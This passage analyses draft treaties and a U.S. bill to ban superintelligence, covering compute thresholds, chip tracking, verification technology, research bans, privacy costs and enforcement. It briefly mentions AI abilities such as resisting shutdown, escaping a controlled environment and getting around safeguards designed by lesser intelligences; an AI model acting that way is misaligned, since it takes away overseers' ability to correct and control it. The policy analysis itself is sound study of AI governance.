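Developers might also split a large run into smaller ones, and neither treaty specifies whether successive runs on the same model add up. But each run above 10²² would need approval, which inspectors could refuse once they noticed the pattern. A developer who kept each run below 10²² would need at least a hundred of them to reach 10²⁴.

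A more serious gap is that a limit on training doesn't restrict the running of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept this, and write that governments need to stop before anyone trains a system that is dangerous to run or can do a substantial part of AI research by itself, because after that they would have to restrict use as well as training. The sponsors of the American bill believe that AI systems can already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, a treaty written in 2025 already needs a limit on use as well. Aguirre's proposal includes one, which caps the running of a system at 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 250,000 H100s deliver in steady use.

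### Chips, and why Berglas changed his mind

Limits on training are easier to enforce if nobody can gather many chips in private. Both treaties measure hardware in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility that outsiders monitor, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

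The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the lower rate used in the table, they would need 18 days and five years. A violator would have to link several small clusters to go faster, so the treaties count separate machines as one cluster if a fast enough connection joins them. Scher and colleagues also add a limit on total memory to make it harder to spread a run over many sites.

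Sanders proposed a cruder restriction on hardware earlier in the year. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This would be simple to enforce, because nobody can hide a building site of that size for long. But it would not limit training in existing data centres, and one with 25,000 H100s could pass the later bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks.

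The draft treaties concentrate on specialised chips that a few factories make, and leave ordinary computers alone. The computer scientist Berglas's early plan to weaken or destroy processors would have affected every computer. He later took the view that nobody could restrict hardware, but the treaties' narrower focus is a good answer to that.

Their answer may not last, however. If a home computer with a good graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, then in a little over five years that much computing would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues foresee this, doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally wrong to try. Berglas will eventually be right unless someone also stops algorithms from improving.

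Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips, as Berglas once wanted, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. As a compromise, they decided against it because the same chips run the AI systems they want people to keep.

### Forbidden research

The treaties are at their most intrusive when they restrict research. If Anyone Builds It lists five kinds:

- better methods for making frontier models more capable or more efficient
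- ways of spreading training across many sites or consumer machines
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort AI research into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor, and banned research, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. The controlled category is so broad that it includes making a permitted chatbot cheaper to run, because that would make AI more efficient.

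The sociologist Hughes's objection that no clear line separates safe AGI research from dangerous research applies most strongly to restrictions on research. A limit on computation partly avoids it. Driving just under the speed limit is about as dangerous as driving just over it, but drivers still know what the law requires. Research has no comparable quantity to measure, and a technique that makes a medical model train faster will usually make a general one train faster too.

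The drafters have two replies. One is to let specialists decide difficult cases, so the office can interpret the boundary and move it as research develops. This gives researchers somebody to ask, but it also gives a few officials great power over a science. The other is to list what people may do instead of what they may not. For training runs above 10²², Scher and colleagues would permit only a whitelist of approved techniques. An inspector then only has to check whether a method is on the list, without judging whether it is dangerous. This answers Hughes effectively for work on large clusters, but it does little about a researcher who tries a new idea on a few chips.

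Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because AI improves through both computation and algorithms, and limiting only one would allow progress through the other. Their argument is strong if the ban has to last for decades. A ban of two or three years could perhaps leave research unrestricted, by starting with a low limit on computation and accepting that better algorithms would make it somewhat less effective.

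An American ban on publishing AI algorithms might be struck down in court. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. The ban would raise the same question about a field with far more researchers and many more harmless uses.

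### What stays legal

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil argued for banning specific dangers, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, rather than whole fields of technology. He thought that broad bans would deprive people of the technology's benefits, require a totalitarian state, and drive the work underground to the least responsible people. But he doubted that narrow bans could work for advanced AI, because a greater intelligence would find a way around any safeguard that a lesser one designed. This doubt supports not building superintelligence more than it supports narrow bans.

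The treaties adopt some of Kurzweil's approach. Existing models would stay in use, and anyone could carry out training runs below 10²² operations without permission. Self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests could receive exemptions, even for runs above the main limit. A hospital that uses AI might notice little change for years, but a machine-learning laboratory might lose most of its research programme.

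Scher and colleagues also answer the charge of totalitarianism. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give unmatched power to between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to people who already expect superintelligence soon. People who think it is distant would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

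The Sanders bill would let companies resume advanced work once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. They would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown or attacking computers without authorisation. This may be harder than it sounds, because engineers can't directly delete an ability from a model. They can train the model to behave differently, then test whether the training worked.

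### Military projects

The draft treaties would bind governments as well as companies. Each member would promise not to carry out forbidden training or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. Neither draft exempts the armed forces, and both list "every supercomputer" among the clusters that owners must declare.

It also creates the problem Coe and Vaynman described, that inspection reveals too much. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the international body's staff may examine all the training code and data. If the Pentagon trained a modest model to analyse satellite pictures, a Chinese official would have to approve it. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they saw. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes less intrusive inspections. Inspectors would treat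 sites differently according to their importance to national security, and would keep the details of a run from other governments unless they found a violation. Armed forces would find this easier to accept, but their rivals would learn less from it.

The American bill may be weaker on this point. According to its sponsors' summaries, which do not mention the armed forces, it would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. American courts generally presume that "person" in a law excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. Whether the ban covers the military would therefore depend largely on how the bill defines "entity". A ban that stopped OpenAI but let the Department of Defense continue would not reassure China.

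### Who decides, and how the ban could end

The two treaties have similar prohibitions but would distribute power very differently.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Approval of runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ | Both American and Chinese inspectors must agree | The agency decides, and 30 days without a reply counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
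| Exemptions for safe uses | The head of the technical body grants them, subject to a veto | Two thirds of the council must agree |
| Start | In stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building | The full ban, without smaller steps first |

The two-member council reflects where the chips and the leading companies are, but either the United States or China could block a lower limit on training, even if better algorithms had made the old one dangerous. A 15-member council avoids this problem because no member has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority, which is eight votes, or six if only ten members attend. Several small states could then outvote both countries on a matter that each considers vital to its security. Neither is likely to accept that, so the smaller council is more realistic.

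Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by a treaty without joining it, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The drafts also differ on how quickly to reach a full ban. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller preliminary steps because they consider the situation already out of hand. Scher and colleagues propose building up to a ban gradually, partly because earlier arms agreements developed that way and partly because governments are not ready for a full ban. A staged start is more politically plausible, but it gives companies more time to install chips and improve algorithms, both of which would make the final agreement harder to enforce.

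All three texts would make, or appear to make, the ban on superintelligence very hard to lift. Scher and colleagues want it to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solved safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. These are more precise than the two conditions in the October 2025 campaign statement, though people could still disagree about what counts as a solved problem.

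The If Anyone Builds It treaty has no end date, and changing its main articles requires every member's agreement, so one government could keep the ban in force forever. A majority of the council, however, can revise the limits on training. If it raised them far enough, companies could resume the AI development the treaty was meant to stop while the ban formally stayed in force.

The American ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposes is called permanent, but any later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. People who dislike permanent bans therefore have less reason to object to the bill, though a foreign government that wants a lasting commitment could rely on it less.

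A member could leave the If Anyone Builds It treaty if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording taken from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and lets the departing state keep its nuclear plants. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A state would gain nothing by leaving if it complied, but a government that wanted to build a superintelligence presumably wouldn't comply, so the clause's effectiveness depends on how other states would respond.

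### Starting with one country

Under the Sanders bill, people who violated or tried to evade its prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business. Fines might not deter a company that expected to earn trillions, but dissolution would prevent it from earning them. Neither penalty reaches a company in another country, and the bill would only commit the United States to seek agreements abroad and use export controls in the meantime.

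Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and an author at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, have each proposed national bans that would grow into a coalition. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote, calls on governments to outlaw superintelligence and some of the abilities that might lead to it, such as escaping from a controlled environment or improving other AI systems at machine speed. Such rules target the danger more directly than a limit on computing operations does. Developers can test for some of these abilities, though testing has its own risks.

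A great advantage of a national ban is that one parliament can pass it without waiting for China. It would also give other countries a text to copy, and a government that had already stopped its own companies could more credibly ask others to do the same. Britain could go first because it would give up relatively little, but for the same reason its example might not persuade anyone.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They conclude that the agreement has to begin with the United States and China and extend to every other country. Their coalition would attract others by reserving AI chips for members, who would have to accept monitoring, and it could use sanctions to press countries that stay out.

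A country could combine the two routes by passing its law now and having it take effect only when named rivals adopt a similar one. This would remove the risk of stopping alone, but the law would have no immediate benefit, because every company could go on training until the last of those rivals acted.

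## How inspectors could check computer chips and research

Frontier training now takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is harder to hide than the small, secret AGI projects that many writers thought possible before 2015. An Nvidia H100 and its cooling draw about a kilowatt, roughly as much as an average American home, so the 25,000 chips in the earlier example would use as much electricity as a sizeable town.

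*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of a limit on computing into three jobs: finding existing chips, tracking new ones as factories make them, and checking what supervised chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first. As algorithms improve, a violator needs fewer chips, and a small hidden cluster is much harder to find than a large one. Tracking and supervision remain effective longer because inspectors follow each chip individually.

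### Finding existing chips

Scher and colleagues would start by requiring owners to declare their chips, then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server builders such as Dell. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records. But the records have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

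Without any legal powers, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, but it used just public sources and looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips it couldn't trace to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these are probably scattered among ordinary businesses, but if they were as fast as H100s, 1% of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about nine days.

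Satellites help inspectors find the largest data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Large transmission lines are another clue, because a site that uses as much electricity as a town needs them. Some factories use that much too, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to confirm that it still makes aluminium.

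The next table shows how quickly Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of different sizes, and how long each cluster would take to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When governments would have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
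| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year |

This order makes sense, because the clusters that could break the ban fastest are also the easiest to find, and a few large sites hold most of the chips. But the timetable doesn't fit the treaty's 120-day deadline for registering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues say that finding clusters of 1,000 chips may or may not be feasible, and that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

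For smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on informants. Any of the electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers a data centre needs might report it. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money and asylum would help less in a country where people could be executed for informing foreigners about a state project.

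If the evidence pointed to a particular building, another government could ask for a challenge inspection. Under the draft treaty, the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, compared with 108 hours under the chemical weapons treaty. However, the whole Executive Council would have to agree to every challenge inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The draft's rule is a serious weakness, because American and Chinese sites matter most. A refusal would at least be informative, and the treaty could treat it as a violation.

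Some proposals would track only new chips, which should soon greatly outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. A hundred thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has ten million or a hundred million.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that goes beside the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher (2025) estimated in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips, though he called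 the figure speculative.

Inspectors at these factories would record each chip and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery until a supervised data centre installed it. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures together would be enough today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

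Their conclusion depends on chip production staying concentrated. China is developing its own supply chain, and inspectors would need the same access there as in Taiwan. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governance through hardware is practical only while a few factories make the chips, and that this period is already ending.

Governments could try out verification methods on exported chips before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reviews ways for the United States to check where exported chips are and who is using them. In one fairly well-established but intrusive method, an auditor on a video call directs a walk through the data centre. Auditors could also check whether the declared use fits the owner's line of business, which is less intrusive but gives weaker evidence. Such trials would expose practical problems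 early. They would reveal less about how well the methods would work on a rival power, because a company that wants to keep buying American chips has a strong reason to cooperate.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Counting chips isn't enough, because a data centre may use the same ones to run an existing chatbot or to train a forbidden model. Later proposals build on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which works roughly as follows:

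1. Every so often, software built into each chip saves a copy of the piece of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to match each saved piece to a transcript.
4. Both sides rerun parts of the training to confirm that the transcript really does produce the saved piece.

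The inspectors can work largely with *hashes*, short codes calculated from a file that identify it without revealing its contents, so they don't need to see the model itself.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, inspectors who examined n of them would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 chips this is 95%, whether the company owns a hundred thousand chips or a million. The calculation assumes that the saved records are genuine, which is hard to ensure. Shavit noted that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, and that many lacked the security features his scheme needs. He presented it as a high-level design with unsolved problems.

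Simpler checks may be enough if the ban covers only training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections constantly, while chips that run a finished model exchange much less data. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest connecting groups of chips with slow cables, so they can answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. This relies on the training methods of 2025. If engineers learn to train models well over slow connections, the cables will do little to prevent large training runs, which is one reason the draft treaties restrict research on such methods.

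Programs can also detect AI training from a computer's use of electricity, memory and network connections. Ansari reports that such programs have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested them against owners trying to evade detection, and errors would be a problem even without evasion. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden, and the program classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag about 500 permitted ones. Inspectors could therefore use such a program to decide which jobs to investigate, but not to prove a violation.

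### Six layers of checks

No single method of checking is reliable enough to satisfy a suspicious rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes six that could back one another up. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use equipment attached from outside: taps that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

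If, for illustration, each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, the three that rely on people would catch 66% of violations and all six would catch 88%. In the earlier example of a state that gains 10 by cheating and loses 5 if caught, inspectors needed a 67% chance of detection to deter cheating. The three layers that rely on people would fall just short of that, and adding the technical layers would exceed it.

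However, the failures of whistleblowers, interviews and human spies would probably be related, because all three depend on somebody in the project being disloyal or careless. A small, loyal team could defeat all of them. The technical layers are valuable largely because they fail for different reasons.

Each side also has to trust the equipment. A chip's own security features could record its work in the most detail, but an American company probably designed the chip and a Taiwanese one made it, so China might suspect hidden functions. External devices partly avoid this problem because both sides can examine them, and engineers could add some of them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world at the single point where it enters and leaves. The recordings would provide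 raw evidence of what the cluster had done, but they would reveal nothing about undeclared chips.

### What engineers have built and what they have only designed

The most ambitious designs would make the chip enforce the rules itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor that checks the chip's work. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reports. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

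Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The next table gives his views and those of Baker and colleagues on some of the main methods.

| Method | Has anyone used it? | What is missing | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Yes, in other fields | Evidence of how well they would expose secret AI projects | Baker and colleagues |
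| Cloud companies' usage records | Yes, for billing and fraud detection | Chips that companies run for themselves | Ansari |
| Programs that recognise training | Yes, with cooperative owners | Tests against deceptive owners | Ansari |
| Network taps and power sensors for verification | Not as a complete system | Methods of analysis, secure equipment, pilot projects | Baker and colleagues |
| Secure meters inside chips | No | A working prototype | Ansari |

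Ansari cites estimates that the secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about the second stage, and think engineers could add the devices to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

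The devices need not make the chips much bigger. One design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. It is less clear how much a sealed enclosure would slow the chip if a second processor had to check everything going in and out.

Inspectors are available sooner and would be fairly cheap. If 200 large data centres each had 20 resident inspectors, and each inspector cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $1.2 billion a year, about the price of 38,000 H100s in 2025. These numbers are guesses, but even a total several times larger would be small for an industry that buys chips by the million.

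No government has yet had to try any of this. Ansari points out that the European Union's AI law and earlier American rules on computing relied on companies to report their own computing totals, with no independent technical check.

Immature verification technology would not necessarily make a ban unsafe. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they say that governments can control declared chips. Chips that were switched off could no longer do useful work, so better verification devices would mainly let people keep using more of their existing AI.

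### Inspectors inside the laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for new devices. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, computer code and records of chip use. They could question employees and walk through the data centres. AI companies already keep detailed records of their experiments, so giving inspectors access to them would be simple.

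Inspections would probably work well at known companies. A large training run involves many people and leaves many records, and inspectors who could read all those records would be hard to fool for long. The proposal is for a slowdown, but the same inspectors could check compliance with a ban. They would still need the chip records and satellites to look for projects elsewhere.

The main drawback is that each side would learn how the other builds its models. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and spies can bribe staff or break into computers. That may be true, but stealing secrets takes time and sometimes fails, whereas these inspectors would be allowed to read almost everything. The reply also does not address the risk that a cheating state could use a rival's best training methods to build a forbidden system sooner. Full access could therefore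 shorten the breakout time that inspection is meant to protect.

AI Frontiers compares the plan with the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but those warheads were under covers. The equivalent for AI would be confirming how much training a company had done without seeing how it was done. The unfinished devices are meant to make this possible. Until they exist, governments have to choose between revealing a lot and switching chips off.

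### What sixteen chips can do

The draft treaties leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unsupervised, partly because such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. This estimate assumes that the chips store each number in 8 bits, the least precise format they commonly use for training, which gives each a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it also assumes that they reach only half the peak:

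16 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, so an ordinary team would take longer. A violator with 16 chips would have to hide the work for at least two years to train one model that would already have been behind the frontier in 2025. That leaves inspectors a comfortable amount of time to detect it, but less as algorithms improve.

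The table shows how many operations it would take in future years to match a model that needs 10²⁴ today, if the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | H100s that could do it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 2 |
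| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | Fewer than 1 |
| 4.2 | 10²² | 1 week | Fewer than 1 |

The last row follows from the fact that the requirement has to fall a hundredfold, which takes

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

By then, anyone could train the equivalent of a model the treaty now forbids, and would not have to report it. The treaty's officials could lower the legal limit, but to keep the original margin they would have to supervise every cluster of more than five chips after one year, and single chips after three. Inspectors already expect to have difficulty finding clusters of 100 chips. The chip meters would also arrive late, because after five and a half years the computation needed to train such a model would have fallen about 400-fold, and 16 H100s could do it in under two days.

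The threefold rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The hundredfold fall would take 2.8 years if the halving time is 5 months and 7.8 years if it is 14.

Later research has made a single rate of progress harder to defend. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most important improvements affect small and large training runs differently. If they help mainly large runs, 16 hidden chips will gain less than the table suggests. But AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which could speed up progress beyond any rate on record. At an assumed tenfold improvement each year, the hundredfold fall would take only two years.

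Even at the slowest of these rates, a limit on computing alone could not last for decades, so both draft treaties also restrict research.

### Checking research

Research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher reports an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test their ideas on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

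Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, and the most useful ones rely on few people being able to do that research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

Interviews are practical only if there are few enough people to see. If one interviewer can see 200 people a year, interviewing 5,000 researchers annually would take 25 interviewers, interviewing 70,000 would take 350, and interviewing ten million would take 50,000. Inspectors could therefore keep in touch with leading researchers, but not with everyone who might have a good idea.

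Inspectors would interview researchers about what they had worked on since the ban began. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent mistreatment, but this could also discourage the researcher from talking. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable, so inspectors would learn more by comparing many accounts of the same project.

Organisations that do related but legal work would have to accept permanent auditors. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI program could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets if the program worked. Inspectors would have to be sure that the program had access to all the code and that nobody could trick it.

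The draft treaty already requires a review of training code for runs above 10²² operations, and Scher would also use this review to catch forbidden research. If the code contained a new method for making general AI more capable, inspectors could stop the run and ask where the method came from. This would keep the results of secret research out of the world's largest data centres, but it would not prevent the research itself.

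The law itself would probably stop most of the work, since few companies would pay for illegal research and few scientists would risk prison to do it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch the 4.2 years in the calculation to 42. Progress may not be proportional to effort, and a few exceptional people could have an outsized effect. Even so, an imperfect research ban could make the limits on chips last much longer.

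In his 2025 talk, Scher called the checks on research one of the treaty's weak points, and in the 2026 paper he remains unsure how easy verification would be. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating research would make it worse. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, whom inspectors can watch. Once AI can do the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, which is another reason to start any ban before then.

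### Privacy, trade secrets and scientific freedom

Checks on research affect individuals far more than checks on large data centres do. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would let officials monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who once worked on forbidden subjects or now work on related ones. Scher and colleagues' version mentions only employment. They also consider software that records what researchers do on their work computers, and secure offices where researchers couldn't take their own phones.

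Some people already accept restrictions like these, for instance when they take jobs with secret government programmes, but they choose those jobs knowing the conditions. A ban would impose them on scientists whose work was legal when they started it, and many would also lose their careers. Governments could soften this by paying them to do other research. Scher and colleagues mention as a model a centre that several countries set up in 1994 to find peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists.

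The restrictions would also harm research outside the forbidden subjects. AI researchers often publish their code and results freely, but under Scher's proposals, those in related fields might have to register their plans and submit their papers for approval. Someone working on medical AI might avoid a promising method because it resembled a forbidden one. Reviewers would have reason to reject doubtful cases, since approving one could mean missing a dangerous idea. An independent appeal and a short deadline for decisions would help, but researchers would still lose their current freedom to try an idea and publish it the next day.

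Companies also have reason to worry that inspectors from a rival country might see their data and methods. A ban on further training would make some of those secrets less commercially valuable, but it would not protect customers' information or the details of military work. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to very large amounts of computing and using technology that keeps this material confidential. Both suggestions suit a ban on large training runs better than a ban on research.

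A government could also use the same tools to control its critics. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programmes among the methods least open to abuse. Lists of scientists, records of their movements and access to their messages are much more dangerous, particularly in countries without independent courts. An international inspectorate might restrain such a government, or it might make the surveillance seem legitimate.

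These burdens would probably grow during a long ban. If algorithms kept improving, officials would have to supervise smaller clusters and more people to get the same assurance, and eventually home computers too. Shavit rejects that last step as highly unacceptable on ethical grounds. A strict research ban early on might avoid it by slowing the improvement in algorithms. Intrusive checks on a few thousand specialists could then spare everyone else the same treatment. The specialists would have good reason to object, and the approach would fail if the research continued elsewhere in secret.

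Whoever controlled devices that can switch off chips could disable a rival's data centres, including those that ran its hospitals or banks. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. That would make abuse harder, but one of those parties could break the ban and use its vote to keep its own chips running.

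## What could be done about a state or company that breaks the ban

Inspectors can discover a forbidden training run, but they can't stop it. Somebody else has to arrest the developers, cut off their supply of chips or disable their data centre, and has to do it in time. A response can succeed only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < breakout time

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence. If it took 10²⁷ operations, a state that expelled the inspectors and seized a million H100s on its own territory could finish the training run in 29 days. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an accused government has five days to explain itself, and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council has approved a visit. Even if nobody stalled, the other members would have only about three weeks left to act.

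### Prosecuting people and companies

Criminal law is the fastest response when a government wants to enforce the ban. Police can enter a known data centre and cut the power within hours, without waiting for a trial. The draft treaty lets each member set its own penalties, but they must be proportionate and severe enough to deter.

The 20-year sentence in the Sanders bill might not deter an executive who expected superintelligence to make him the most powerful person alive. But he would need many engineers willing to take the same risk for a smaller reward. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to stay employed and within the law, so a clear ban might leave a forbidden project without staff before any prosecutor acted.

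National law doesn't stop a company if its government tolerates the work or if the company is secretly working for that government. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but the United States and China are not members.

### Withholding chips and the machines that make them

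Export controls can work against a foreign state as long as it needs foreign technology. Members of the draft treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside it. Among members, chip sales would have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales would not. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, bought equipment and built its own factories could keep producing chips after leaving the treaty.

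The United States has tried export controls on China, barring the sale of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 slowed to comply with the rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. Smugglers brought other chips into China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100.

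Export controls on chips made them scarcer and more expensive in China but did not keep Chinese companies far behind the frontier. The controls on chipmaking machinery have been harder to get around, because only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. Neither kind of control affects chips that a country already has, so controls do little to stop a state that has just broken the ban. Years of controls beforehand, though, could leave that state with far fewer chips.

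### Sanctions on Iran and North Korea

Sanctions can hurt any state that depends on trade, but they work slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium. By 2013 it had about 19,000. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits in return for relief from most of the sanctions. The American government estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

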